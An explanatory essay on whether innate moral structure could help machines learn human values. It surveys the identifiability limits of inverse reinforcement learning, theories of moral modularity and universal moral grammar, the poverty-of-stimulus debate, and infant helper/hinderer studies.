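# Innate moral structure as an aid to learning human values, and the modularity of moral cognition

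## Innate structure, moral modules and why a value learner needs prior assumptions

Value learning is the attempt to have a machine infer what people value from their behaviour, speech or judgments, and then act on it. Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers argue that the machine should start with some moral structure already in place, as humans may do. Whether humans do is an old dispute. Moral nativists hold that some specifically moral structure is innate, meaning that a child has it before the relevant experience rather than because of it. Some of them describe a moral module, a mental mechanism specialised for moral judgment that works, and can break down, largely independently of other mechanisms. Their opponents describe a distributed disposition, a tendency to judge and act morally that arises from many general mechanisms working together, none of them dedicated to morality.

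An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. A prior, meaning the probabilities a learner gives to hypotheses before it sees the data, is one way to express an inductive bias, and the architecture of a neural network can be another. Every learner needs some inductive bias, because any finite set of observations fits many rules. The need is more severe when learning values, because it remains even when the observations are complete.

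### What behaviour leaves open

The standard method for inferring values from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program has a reward function, a rule that scores how good its present situation is, and it searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. The inverse method starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that explains it. Most versions assume that the person being observed chooses optimally, or optimally apart from random mistakes.

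Even if a person always chooses perfectly, their behaviour does not fully reveal their reward function. Adding to any reward function a bonus for arriving in each situation and a matching penalty for leaving it, with the usual discount for delay, does not change the best course of action. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the theorem that, in a fixed environment, behaviour determines the reward function only up to adjustments of this sort, however rich the data. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the different assumptions that economists and machine-learning researchers use to deal with this problem. In some settings, for example, they can treat the reward as known and infer the person's beliefs from the behaviour instead. This ambiguity is fairly mild, and observing the same person choose perfectly in enough different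 environments can remove most of it.

People forget things, plan badly and change their minds about the future as it gets closer. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) therefore splits a person into two unknowns, a reward function R and a planner p. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion, and it turns a reward function into a policy π, which is a choice for every situation. The machine observes only the policy and has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

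Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine has a perfect model of the human's policy π, so it can already predict every choice and further observation adds nothing. Every reward function R is still possible, because for any R there is a planner that produces the observed behaviour, such as the trivial planner that ignores R and always outputs π.

Suppose someone who can have cake or salad always picks cake. One hypothesis is that cake is worth 1 to this person and salad −1, and the person always picks the option worth more. Another is that salad is worth 1 and cake −1, and the person always picks the option worth less. Both hypotheses predict cake with probability 1. By Bayes' rule, an observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to it. Here that ratio is 1, so a machine's odds never change from where they started, whether that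 was even or 99 to 1, however many choices it observes. Asking the person does not settle it either, because saying "I love cake" is also behaviour, and someone who always chooses badly might also always answer badly.

People do sometimes behave as the salad hypothesis describes, absurd as it sounds. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a task in which children see a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and know that they will get the tray they do not point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five anyway. A machine that assumed their choices matched their preferences would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

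The machine also has to act on its conclusion. If it serves salad to a cake lover, its loss is as large as possible, and if it chooses by coin toss, its average loss is still half that. Armstrong and Mindermann take a general version of this result from earlier work on corrupted reward signals. For any policy the machine follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

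Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, is the usual remedy for too many hypotheses, but it cannot separate a person's values from their exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. The reversed planner, −p, treats any reward function the way p would treat its negative, so −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), the original policy. A program for the reversed pair needs little more than two extra minus signs, so the two explanations are about equally simple.

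Some very short explanations of a person's behaviour are useless. For example, a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else counts every mistake as a success. An explanation that people would accept has to include a lot of detail about human error, such as why the last digits of someone's social security number affect what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture, with qualitative support, that a simplicity prior favours the useless explanations. They also note that simplicity depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right explanation is the shortest, but they would already need to know the right explanation. The reversal argument does not depend on this conjecture and is more damaging.

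Yet nobody who watches the cake-eater takes the salad hypothesis seriously, and people often agree about each other's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that humans share priors that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. These priors, which they call normative assumptions, are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They probably don't need to be elaborate. Unlike the machine in the theorem, a human observer has appetites and a brain much like those of the person they are watching. Part of what humans share may be just the expectation that other people are like themselves.

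How much a machine can infer about a person's preferences depends heavily on what it assumes about the person. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) compares two assumptions. If the machine assumes only that the person learns well enough to have little regret in the long run, it can identify the person's favourite action in each situation, but not how the other actions compare in general. If it assumes that the person picks each option with a probability that grows exponentially with the option's value, it can also learn from occasional bad choices and bound its error about the whole reward function, though real people do not fit that formula exactly.

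Another approach is to accept the ambiguity. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) have the machine keep every reward function that fits the feedback and choose the option with the best worst-case result across them. This is sensible when the set of functions is fairly small. But when the machine knows nothing about the person's rationality, the set contains every possible reward function, and the most cautious choice is no better than the coin toss.

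So some assumption has to come from outside the data. Innate moral structure is one candidate, but the theorem doesn't favour it over the others. An engineer could instead build in the assumption that people mostly choose what they like, which is about rationality and has no moral content. Picking better data doesn't remove the need for assumptions either. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that somebody must still decide whose behaviour the machine should learn from, and whether to leave out people who are plainly unethical. And a misspecified prior, one that rules out the truth or gives it far too little probability, can make a machine confidently wrong.

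### What could be innate

The phrase "innate moral structure" covers at least three different proposals, which would help a machine to different degrees.

The most ambitious proposal is that moral rules are innate. Heyes (2019), in *Is morality a gadget?*, a critique of moral nativism, cites the suggestion that humans inherit a propensity to develop particular rules, such as a ban on sex with a sibling. Such a rule needs definite content, which is harder to specify than it looks. Prinz, in *Is Morality Innate?*, considers the most obvious candidate, a universal ban on harm. Cultures have permitted harm for punishment, conquest, beauty and fun. Prinz argues that the rule "avoid harm except where harm is acceptable" is empty, because it would be just as true with any other verb in place of "harm".

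A learner could instead start with moral concepts but no rules. With a concept of intention it could tell a shove from a stumble, and with a concept of harm it could see what a burn and a theft have in common. It would still have to learn from the people around it which of these things they condemn. Moral foundations theory, which holds that evolution has prepared people to respond to matters such as care, fairness and loyalty, mostly fits this view. People use the concept of intention to make sense of almost any action, so it could be innate without being specifically moral. It would still help with the cake-eater, because a machine with that concept can at least represent the idea of a mistake.

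The most modest proposal is that only drives or learning biases are innate, and that these have no moral content. Prinz accepts that people dislike seeing others in distress, but a scream is also a sign of danger, so this dislike may resemble the alarm people feel at the sight of a snake. Prinz also accepts that humans are innately sociable, but remarks that "make friends" is not a moral injunction. People who care about their friends will tend to make rules against hurting them as a by-product of this sociability. Sotala describes how drives could lead to values more generally. Animals cannot observe their own evolutionary fitness, so natural selection favours those that find rewarding the things that went with fitness in the past. On this account, the reward function is innate, and animals learn to value whatever has led to those rewards.

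In a dissertation on moral nativism, Rex (2016) similarly divides the nativist research programmes into universal moral grammar, mental modules for separate moral domains, and evolved biases in how norms arise and spread. The two divisions match only loosely, because a claim about modules concerns how the mind is divided rather than which rules or concepts it contains.

### What counts as a module

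Cognitive scientists owe their most influential idea of a module to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who listed nine typical features in 1983. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), a system is modular in Fodor's sense if it has most of the nine to an appreciable degree. Four of them matter most for morality:

- Domain specificity: the system deals with a narrow range of inputs, such as faces.
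- Encapsulation: while it works, the system cannot draw on what the rest of the mind knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with arrowheads pointing in opposite directions go on looking unequal even to someone who has just measured them.
- Speed: the system finishes in half a second or less. People who repeat speech aloud as they hear it lag behind by about a quarter of a second.
- Characteristic breakdown: damage can impair one ability and leave the others alone. Some people lose the ability to recognise faces and are otherwise cognitively normal.

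Fodor treated encapsulation as more or less essential to modules, and thought that only perception, language and similar systems had it. He thought reasoning lacked it because anything a person knows might be relevant to what they should believe. The same argument counts against a strict moral module. The verdict on a shooting can depend on whether the gunman knew the gun was loaded, or on what the victim had said an hour earlier. A nativist could reply that only a quick first reaction is encapsulated and that slower thought revises it, which is coherent but a much smaller claim about morality.

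Evolutionary psychologists use the word "module" more loosely. In *Modularity in Cognition*, Barrett and Kurzban (2006) define a module as a mechanism that natural selection has specialised for some function. Whether it is also fast or encapsulated has to be tested case by case. This definition affects how experiments are interpreted. One group of psychologists found that people judged jealousy differently when they had to remember a string of digits at the same time, and concluded that there was no automatic jealousy module. Barrett and Kurzban reply with a well-known study in which people counting the passes in a ball game fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit, a result that is not taken to show that vision lacks specialised, evolved machinery.

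That reply is fair, but under the looser definition, "morality is modular" commits a nativist to very little. Barrett and Kurzban themselves say that asking whether a system "is or is not" modular is not useful, since all brain systems carry out specific tasks. Samuels (2026), in *Modularity*, describes another usage, associated with the linguist Noam Chomsky, in which a module can be an innate body of information about one subject. The moral grammar hypothesis, which models moral knowledge on Chomsky's account of language, is closest to this usage. The definition of a moral module given at the start falls between Fodor's and Barrett and Kurzban's. It requires that a mechanism be specialised and able to break down separately from others, but leaves open whether it is fast, encapsulated or innate.

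### Why innateness and modularity are separate questions

Innateness is one of Fodor's nine features of modularity, and Prinz defines an innate trait as one that people acquire through psychological mechanisms dedicated to it. Both choices link innateness to modularity, but the two are worth separating because either can occur without the other.

| | Specialised for one kind of task | Used for many kinds of task |
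|---|---|---|
| Innate | Colour vision; a moral module, if nativists of that sort are right | Learning from reward and punishment; perhaps a general empathy |
| Learned | Reading; perhaps some moral skills that a culture trains | Listing pros and cons before a decision; moral beliefs that people reach in that way |

Reading is the clearest case of a skill that is both specialised and learned. Writing is too recent for humans to have evolved a brain region for it (*Visual Word Form Area demonstrates individual and task-agnostic consistency but inter-individual variability*). Yet literate adults have a patch of visual cortex, the visual word form area, that responds selectively to strings of letters. Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, followed its development by scanning ten six-year-olds six or seven times each, before and during their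 first year of school. Reading can also be lost on its own. In 1892 the neurologist Déjerine described a patient, Monsieur C., who could no longer read after damage to this part of the brain, though he could still write and had no other cognitive disorder (Fernandes and Kolinsky, 2015, *The impact of learning to read on visual processing*).

The word area is not a perfect Fodorian module. Chauhan, McCook and White (2024), in *Reading Reshapes Stimulus Selectivity in the Visual Word Form Area*, scanned 16 adults and found that the area responded more to letters than to unfamiliar characters even when people were ignoring both, which looks automatic. But it responded more strongly to words when people were trying to read. The review *The reading brain* reports that, before children can read, the future word area already has stronger connections to the brain's language network. An innate layout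 seems to influence where the skill ends up, while the skill itself comes from schooling. Heyes thinks that much of what is distinctive in human thought develops this way, including language and the ability to read other people's minds. Heyes calls such abilities cognitive gadgets, which children build from older inherited parts through contact with other people.

Conversely, a general empathy could be innate without being a moral module. Suppose babies are born with a tendency to catch the feelings of those around them. This tendency would operate when they share a joke or panic in a crowd as well as when they see cruelty, so it would not be specific to morality. Whether such a tendency is innate remains open. Heyes points to a 1971 experiment in which newborns cried more at recordings of their own crying than at another newborn's, which is odd if the crying is an inherited response to the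 distress of others. In a later experiment, adults saw people grimace while they themselves were smiling, or the reverse. After only 16 such trials, their faces tended to respond to other people's expressions in the wrong direction. Heyes concedes that heavy training might override an inherited response. Sixteen trials is not heavy training, but a response that changes so easily in adults could still have been present at birth.

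Some philosophers would abandon the distinction between innate and acquired traits altogether, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics*. A rougher version is enough for value learning, because the engineer has to decide what to supply before training and what to leave to it. If a moral module is learned, as reading is, a machine with suitable general equipment and the right training might develop one without anyone designing it. If morality instead develops from an innate but general empathy, the engineer would have to supply the empathy, and could not expect to find a separate moral part of the human brain to copy. Specialisation and innateness also need separate evidence. A patient who lost only moral judgment would show that the ability is specialised, as Monsieur C. did for reading, but not whether it is innate.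 A newborn's preference for kindness would be evidence about the origin of that preference, but would not show that it comes from a dedicated mechanism.

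## The moral grammar hypothesis and the poverty of the stimulus

According to the moral grammar hypothesis, people judge actions by rules they are not aware of, much as they can hear that a sentence is wrong without knowing which rule of grammar it breaks. Its defenders hold that this system of rules is specialised for moral judgment and that part of it is innate. If they are right, an engineer could in principle write the rules down and give them to a machine before it observes anyone.

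The comparison with language comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who suggested in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that a theory of people's sense of justice would resemble a linguist's theory of what native speakers know. Noam Chomsky had argued that speakers can understand endless new sentences because they unconsciously know a system of rules. He held that children learn this system quickly because its general form, universal grammar, is innate. Rawls saw the same open-endedness in morality. As Martin (2012) explains in *Against the Linguistic Analogy*, a critique of the hypothesis, people can judge a potentially infinite variety of cases after limited experience. *Reviving Rawls' Linguistic Analogy* (Hauser, Young and Cushman, 2008) traces the idea from Rawls to the philosophers Gilbert Harman and Susan Dwyer and the legal scholar John Mikhail. It raises the possibility that each child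 uses a universal moral grammar to build their community's particular moral grammar.

Mikhail (2007) has worked the idea out in the most detail. *Universal moral grammar* argues that the pattern of people's judgments implies a moral grammar, and that children acquire this grammar from too little evidence to have learned all of it. Martin points out that the second argument depends on the first, because if adults have no moral grammar, there is no acquisition to explain. Mikhail claims only "at least modest support" for the hypothesis as a whole.

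### From a story to a verdict

Mikhail's main examples are trolley problems. In the bystander case, a runaway train is heading for five people, and a bystander can throw a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the train is to push a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Either action kills one person and saves five, yet most people judge that throwing the switch is permissible and pushing the man is wrong.

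The stories do not mention means, side effects or assault, so people must work these out for themselves. In Mikhail's model, they do so in four steps:

1. Temporal structure: the model puts the events in order. The bystander throws the switch, the train turns, and it hits the man. On the footbridge, the push comes first, then the collision, and then the train stops.
2. Causal structure: it breaks each action into causes and effects. Throwing the switch causes the train to change course, which causes it both to miss the five and to hit the one. Pushing the man causes his body to meet the train, which causes the train to stop.
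3. Moral structure: it marks effects as good or bad. A death is bad, and preventing a death is good.
4. Intentional structure: unless the story suggests otherwise, it treats the good effect as the agent's aim and works backwards from there. Whatever brings the good effect about is a means, and any other result is a side effect.

In the bystander case, hitting the man is a side effect, because the five would be just as safe if the side track were empty. In the footbridge case, contact with the man is the means of saving them, because the train would not stop without him.

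The model then applies two deontic rules, meaning rules about what is forbidden, permitted or required. One is a ban on intentional battery, which forbids purposely or knowingly causing harmful contact with another person. Both actions break it, since the bystander knows that the train will hit the man. The other is the principle of double effect, which can excuse an otherwise forbidden act, but only if:

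- the agent does not intend the forbidden act itself, even as a means;
- the agent intends the good effects and not the bad ones;
- the good effects outweigh the bad ones;
- no morally better option is available.

Throwing the switch meets all four conditions. The push fails because the battery is the means of rescue.

Mikhail has a good reason for basing the rule on battery rather than killing. The five would be safe even if the man on the footbridge survived the collision, so his death is arguably a side effect too, but pushing him is battery whether or not he dies.

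### How people answer

Mikhail's original test of the two cases had only 40 participants, according to his lecture slides (2017). In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) tested them on a much larger group, visitors to a Harvard website. In their version of the bystander case, a passenger turns the train. Among the 2,646 people who saw one of these two cases first, 89% of those who read about the passenger judged the action permissible, compared with 11% of those who read about the push.

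The gap appeared in all 33 groups the researchers first checked, which they defined by traits such as age, religion, education and nationality. This consistency is impressive, but it is weak evidence of a universal grammar because everyone took the test in English and 2,218 of the 2,646 participants were American.

Apart from the distinction between means and side effects, the push also differs from the switch because it involves touching the victim and creates a new threat instead of redirecting an existing one. Hauser and colleagues therefore wrote a more closely matched pair of cases, in which someone throws a switch both times. The side track now loops back to the main line, so turning the train saves the five only if something on the loop stops it. In one version a heavy man stops it. In the other a heavy object stops it, and a man is standing in front of the object. Among 2,612 people,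 72% said turning the train was permissible when hitting the man was a side effect, and 56% when it was the means.

Since the stories otherwise match, something like the principle of double effect does seem to influence people, but only slightly. The effect size was 0.17, compared with 0.78 for the switch and the push. A bigger problem for Mikhail is that a majority, 56%, favoured something the model forbids. A nativist can reply that people often break rules of grammar they know, because they are tired or distracted, and that moral judgments may be noisy in the same way. That is possible, but a rule that most people's answers contradict needs other evidence to support it.

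People also rarely drew the distinction when they saw both loop cases in one session. Only 5.8% gave different answers, which the researchers attributed to the nearly identical wording. The researchers later wrote to people who had seen only one of the cases and had answered in line with the principle. Of the 207 who replied, after an average of 20 weeks, 33% judged the side-effect case permissible and the means case impermissible.

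Hauser and colleagues then asked 597 people who had allowed the switch and condemned the push to explain their judgments. They accepted any factual difference between the stories as a sufficient explanation, however irrelevant it might seem. They set aside blank answers and answers that added facts to the story. Of the remaining 330 people, 70% still failed to give a sufficient explanation. Some said it was a gut feeling. Others defended the switch by counting lives and rejected the push because killing is wrong, without reconciling the two. People who had read some moral philosophy did only a little better, with 41% giving a sufficient explanation compared with 27% of the rest.

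This is good evidence that most people do not reach their verdicts by consciously applying a principle, but it does not show that they apply one unconsciously. Cushman (2014), who worked on the web study, accepts that double effect describes a consistent feature of moral judgment, but observes that most psychological theories treat it as an accidental by-product of how the mind works. Ordinary planning could produce such a by-product. Someone planning a rescue works back from the goal to the steps that would achieve it, and so has to consider pushing the man, whereas the death on the side track is never one of the steps. If this is why the push seems worse, people are judging it with the same mental processes they use to plan everyday tasks.

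Psychologists have also found that trolley judgments shift with the order of the cases, the distance to the victim and whether the agent is on the train or beside the track. Martin adds that men and women differ in their judgments, and that people favour the young, their relatives and members of their own group. Martin argues that, given these patterns, either Mikhail's model contains the wrong rules or a grammar is the wrong kind of model. Mikhail could add rules to cover the new patterns, but each addition would make the grammar less like a compact system that explains many judgments.

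### The argument from poverty of the stimulus

Even a perfect match between rules and judgments would not show where the rules came from. For that, nativists rely on the poverty of the moral stimulus, the argument that children's moral knowledge outruns the evidence they receive. Adapted from Prinz's statement of the linguistic version, it runs:

1. By a certain age, children have a particular moral rule or distinction.
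2. The evidence they have met by that age fits many other rules equally well.
3. Domain-general learning could not pick out the right rule from that evidence.
4. Therefore, something innate and specific to morality must narrow the choice.

The argument is roughly valid, so its success depends on its premises. The third is the hardest to establish because it covers every general learning method, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Language models are a challenge to it because they learn many moral distinctions from text, though they train on far more words than a child hears.

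Dwyer's version concerns the difference between moral rules and conventions. In the standard experiment, a researcher asks a child about hitting someone and about breaking a convention, such as talking in class without permission. The child then hears that the teacher has no rule against either. Children tend to answer that talking would now be fine but hitting would still be wrong. Dwyer holds that children between two and three are sensitive to this difference. Parents do not explain the difference to them, punish both kinds of offence, and use widely varying methods, yet children all over the world seem to end up with the same distinction.

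Prinz replies that children receive richer evidence than Dwyer allows. Parents tend to respond to moral offences with force and talk of rights, and to breaches of convention with reasons about social order. Researchers have observed this among parents of three-year-olds, and different styles of discipline also appear in Japan and India. Children also learn from their peers, who may ridicule a child for wearing pyjamas to school but get angry at one who starts fights. Prinz describes a party with four children aged about eighteen months, where parents scolded those who hurt others, sat them in a corner and made them apologise, but never got angry about manners.

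Dwyer could answer that children still have to generalise, since no child learns by trial and error that axe murder is wrong. Prinz thinks that "don't hurt people", which adults do say to children, is general enough to cover it. Where adults give no such general instruction, as with rules about rank or sex, Prinz predicts that children will guess adult values badly. That prediction makes the dispute testable. A nativist needs a case in which children reliably guess right without enough instruction, and Prinz knows of none.

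The first premise is also open to doubt. *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality* (Kelly and Stich, 2008) acknowledges that researchers have found the standard pattern in many countries and in children as young as three and a half. But most of these experiments used textbook examples, such as hitting for moral offences and table manners for conventions. Kelly and Stich argue that the pattern does not hold across a wider range of cases. Some people, for instance, think it morally wrong to clean a toilet with the national flag, although it hurts nobody. If adults do not make the neat distinction, researchers do not need to explain how children acquire it.

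A child who had grown up without any moral teaching would provide a more direct test. Prinz discusses the closest recorded case, a boy of about twelve who came out of a French forest in 1799. His teacher, Jean-Marc-Gaspard Itard, named him Victor and later tested his sense of justice by suddenly punishing him after a good lesson. Victor, who had always accepted punishment when he deserved it, fought back and bit Itard's hand. Itard took this as proof that Victor had a sense of justice. But by then Itard had spent a long time punishing him for theft, so Victor had already received some moral teaching. He had also come to expect praise after lessons, and even rats can turn violent when they are punished instead of getting a reward they expect.

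### What children have to learn

The philosopher Chandra Sripada objects that what children learn is too simple to need innate help. He thinks they learn a list of instructions that adults say aloud, such as "share your toys" and "don't hit other children". Mikhail replies that even young children know something closer to a legal code. Three- and four-year-olds use a person's purpose to distinguish two acts with the same result. At four or five, children think an accomplice deserves less punishment than the main offender. At five or six, they excuse someone who was mistaken about the facts, but not someone who was mistaken about right and wrong.

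Mikhail also offers a legal explanation for reactions to cases like the footbridge, which the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues had attributed to the emotional force of "personal" harm. In *Any Animal Whatever*, he went through 25 of their scenarios and found that 22 met the legal definition of battery or intentional homicide. Two more described rape and sexual battery, and the last described negligence. So people may have been reacting to recognisable crimes rather than to how personal the harm was. But the match between law and intuition does not show that either is innate, because people with these intuitions wrote the laws, and people who grow up under the laws learn what counts as a crime.

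The evidence for complex moral knowledge comes mostly from adults, who made the subtle judgments about the loop and footbridge cases after decades in which they could have learned them. The evidence for early moral knowledge comes mostly from small children, and it concerns purposes, mistakes and fair punishment, which are common topics in family life. Adults often ask small children, "Did you do it on purpose?" Experiments with infants, who have had very little teaching, test more directly whether moral knowledge is innate.

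The comparison with language looks weakest on teaching. Parents rarely explain grammar and usually could not, but they do explain morality, with stories, apologies and questions about how the other child feels. In *Moral Nativism: A Sceptical Response*, Sterelny accepts that the ability to think in terms of norms develops reliably and is probably an evolutionary adaptation, but denies that this ability needs a moral grammar. Sterelny argues that adults organise the world in which children learn, and that this scaffolding, which can be a product of human history just as the brain is, can make development reliable.

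The best nativist answer to this uses the web study. If most adults cannot say why they allow the switch and condemn the push, they can hardly be teaching the difference explicitly. Yet people can pass on distinctions they cannot state. Children pick up their parents' accent even though neither they nor their parents can describe it, and a parent who is a little angrier about a shove than about a collision gives the child information about means and side effects. We have no record of how often children receive signals like these, so neither nativists nor their critics can show whether children get enough evidence to learn the distinction.

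### Limits of the comparison with language

Emmanuel Dupoux and Pierre Jacob question the analogy between morality and language in *Universal Moral Grammar: A Critical Appraisal* (2007). They ask whether moral competence is modular, whether it has the layered structure of a grammar, and whether it varies across cultures the way languages do. They conclude that grammatical concepts are of limited value for studying moral judgment.

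Arguments can change people's moral verdicts, for example by persuading them to accept acts they used to condemn, but no argument can make "the cat the chased dog" sound like normal English. Mikhail's model has a layered structure, in which acts serve as means to further ends, but actions in general have that structure. When someone grinds beans to make coffee and wakes the baby, grinding the beans is the means, making coffee is the end, and waking the baby is a side effect. The only specifically moral parts of the model are the labelling of effects and the deontic rules, and these need little grammar.

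Chomsky explained the differences between languages by innate parameters, each with a few possible settings. One parameter determines whether a language puts words like "in" before or after the noun. Hauser proposed that culture sets moral parameters in a similar way, including whether relatives may kill an adulterous woman, and that once these are set, a second morality is as hard to acquire as a second language. But some moral differences are matters of degree, which a parameter with two or three settings explains poorly. Prinz cites experiments in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Western players offer about 45% on average, the Machiguenga of Peru offered 26%, and other societies differed from both.

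In *Moral Nativism: Some Controversies*, Rex and Abrantes (2016) likewise find little evidence that moral judgments follow Chomsky's model of principles and parameters. They do think people learn moral rules so easily that the brain must be prepared for them in some way, though this preparation could be much less specific than a grammar.

### An innate mechanism without innate norms

Sripada and the philosopher Stephen Stich propose a middle position, in which evolution supplied a mechanism for acquiring norms but not the norms themselves. Kelly and Stich describe the facts this proposal is meant to explain. Every known society has norms and punishes people who break them. Children know some norms by the age of three to five, and much of the variety among adults is already present in children by nine. Norms differ dramatically between societies, and children take on those of the group they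 grow up in, whatever their ancestry.

The proposal has two parts. An acquisition mechanism detects signs that people punish some kind of behaviour, then infers and stores the rule behind the punishment. It works automatically, though it may gradually shut down from late adolescence. An execution mechanism then detects violations of the stored rules and produces two motives, one to obey the rule and one to punish people who break it. These motives are intrinsic, meaning they do not depend on what the person expects to gain or lose. For example, someone who has only learned that speeding brings fines slows down near cameras, while someone who has internalised a norm against speeding also slows down on an empty road and resents drivers who don't.

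This view fits the cultural evidence better than innate rules do, and it survives most of the objections to moral grammar. The case for it is still indirect. Prinz would explain the same facts by general learning. In his account, parents everywhere use penalties, which attach bad feelings to certain acts, and those feelings can remain when nobody is watching. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would need to show that people learn norms differently from how they learn to avoid other things that bring punishment, such as touching a hot stove.

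The mechanism would also not be strictly a moral module, because it handles rules about food and burial as readily as rules about violence. A machine with such a mechanism would adopt whatever rules its community enforced. Prinz mentions the Ilongot of Luzon, among whom a boy did not count as a man until he had taken the head of an innocent person from another village, and a good norm learner raised there would have learned to approve of this practice.

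### Learning narrow rules from a few examples

Demaree-Cotton and Kahane (2018), in *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment*, describe how the field has shifted from strong nativism towards the study of moral learning. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), the philosopher Shaun Nichols and colleagues give the strongest learning-based reply to the poverty argument. They dispute its third premise, that general learning could not pick out the right rule.

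A child who hears "don't hit" could understand it as a rule about acts, which forbids the child to hit anyone, or as a rule about outcomes, which requires the child to prevent hitting in general. Under the outcome rule, a child who let a brother hit someone would also be at fault, and it could be right to hit one person to stop two others from being hit. Adults treat most such rules as rules about acts, but they seldom say so. Every example of a child getting into trouble for hitting fits both rules, so the examples never contradict the broader outcome rule.

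Nichols and colleagues argue that children can still choose correctly by the size principle, which psychologists had already applied to how children learn words. If examples are a random sample of what a rule forbids, a rule that covers fewer kinds of case gives each example a higher probability. For a rule covering *k* equally likely kinds of case, the probability of *n* particular examples is (1/*k*)ⁿ.

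Suppose the narrow rule covers 4 kinds of case, and the broad rule covers those 4 and 8 others. A child sees five examples that all fit the narrow rule. Their probability is (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024, under the narrow rule, and (1/12)⁵, or 1 in 248,832, under the broad one. The ratio is 3⁵, so the examples favour the narrow rule by 243 to 1. Even a child who initially thought the broad rule ten times more likely would end up favouring the narrow one by about 24 to 1. If letting things happen were also forbidden, the child would probably have seen someone get into trouble for it.

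For the cake-eater, both hypotheses gave every choice the same probability, so the odds did not change. Here the hypotheses make different predictions, so a handful of examples is enough to tell them apart. Nichols and colleagues also found that, in recorded speech to children, adults' rules overwhelmingly concerned what the child does. In their experiments, adults learned invented rules from examples. Those who saw only forbidden acts usually interpreted the rule narrowly, while those who also saw examples of letting something happen interpreted it more broadly.

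The size of the effect depends on how the examples are assumed to be sampled. Parents respond to what their children actually do, and toddlers may rarely be in a position to prevent harm. In that case the missing examples would be missing under either rule, and in the extreme the ratio falls to 1. Real children are probably somewhere in between, so 243 to 1 is better read as an illustration than an estimate.

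A rule about acts also fails to explain both trolley verdicts. It explains why people refuse to push the man even to prevent five deaths, but throwing the switch is also an act that kills someone, and 89% allowed it. To reach both verdicts, a child would need a still narrower rule, perhaps one against harming people as a means. The examples supporting that rule are less clear-cut, because parents also scold children for side effects, such as knocking over a sibling while chasing a ball. In the simple version of the calculation, one such example reduces the probability of the narrower rule to zero.

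The size principle also cannot explain where the hypotheses come from. It selects among rules that the child can already represent, and a child who could not distinguish doing something from letting it happen could not consider either reading of "don't hit". Nichols and colleagues take the candidate rules as given. A nativist could say that these candidates are the innate structure, but concepts such as act, outcome and intention are not specifically moral, so claiming that they are innate is a much weaker form of nativism than claiming that a ban on battery is innate. Children might also learn some of these concepts from experience with objects and people. An engineer building a Bayesian machine to learn rules in this way would have to decide which rules it can represent and how probable each one is before the first example.

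## What infants prefer: the helper and hinderer experiments

Babies cannot state a moral verdict, so psychologists who test them for innate moral knowledge record where they look and what they reach for. These measures could reflect any of the following:

- Attentional bias: the infant looks at some events more than others.
- Social preference: the infant favours some individuals over others.
- Moral judgment: the infant treats an act as right or wrong, and the one who did it as deserving praise or blame.

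An infant could pay more attention to one character without preferring it, just as adults stare at car crashes they do not enjoy. It could also prefer one character without judging it morally, since people like each other for many reasons unrelated to morality.

### The hill experiment

*Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2007) reports the best-known experiment in this field, a puppet show for infants of six and ten months. A character with large eyes, the climber, tried to get up a steep hill and slid back. Then either a helper pushed it up from below or a hinderer pushed it down from above. The infants watched both scenes repeatedly until their attention dropped (habituation), and could then reach for either the helper or the hinderer. Fourteen of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper.

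Other infants chose between one of these characters and a neutral one. They preferred the helper to the neutral character and the neutral character to the hinderer, so they seemed to both like helping and dislike hindering. When the researchers replaced the climber with a lifeless object, infants no longer favoured the character that pushed it up.

Goldman, in *Origins of morality puppet show style*, quotes Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom's main reason for comparing these choices to moral judgments. The infants had never dealt with the characters and had nothing to gain from either, so they responded as unbiased third parties. The researchers also argued that such an early ability is probably a biological adaptation. Hamlin (2013), in *Moral Judgment and Action in Preverbal Infants and Toddlers*, describes the more ambitious idea of an innate "moral core" that stays largely intact throughout life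 and constrains how later experience shapes a person's morality.

According to the lecture notes *Appendix: Origins of Moral Psychology*, Hamlin thinks a moral sense requires helpfulness towards others, the ability to tell helpful acts from antisocial ones, and a tendency towards retribution. The hill experiment, in which babies reach for a puppet, mainly tests the second. By six months, a baby has also had time to learn that people who help it bring food and comfort.

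Scarf and colleagues (2012) suggested a simpler explanation of the choices in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*. In the original show, the climber bounced up and down when it reached the top of the hill, and infants may have liked the helper because it appeared together with this fun event. When the researchers made the climber bounce at the bottom instead, infants tended to choose the hinderer.

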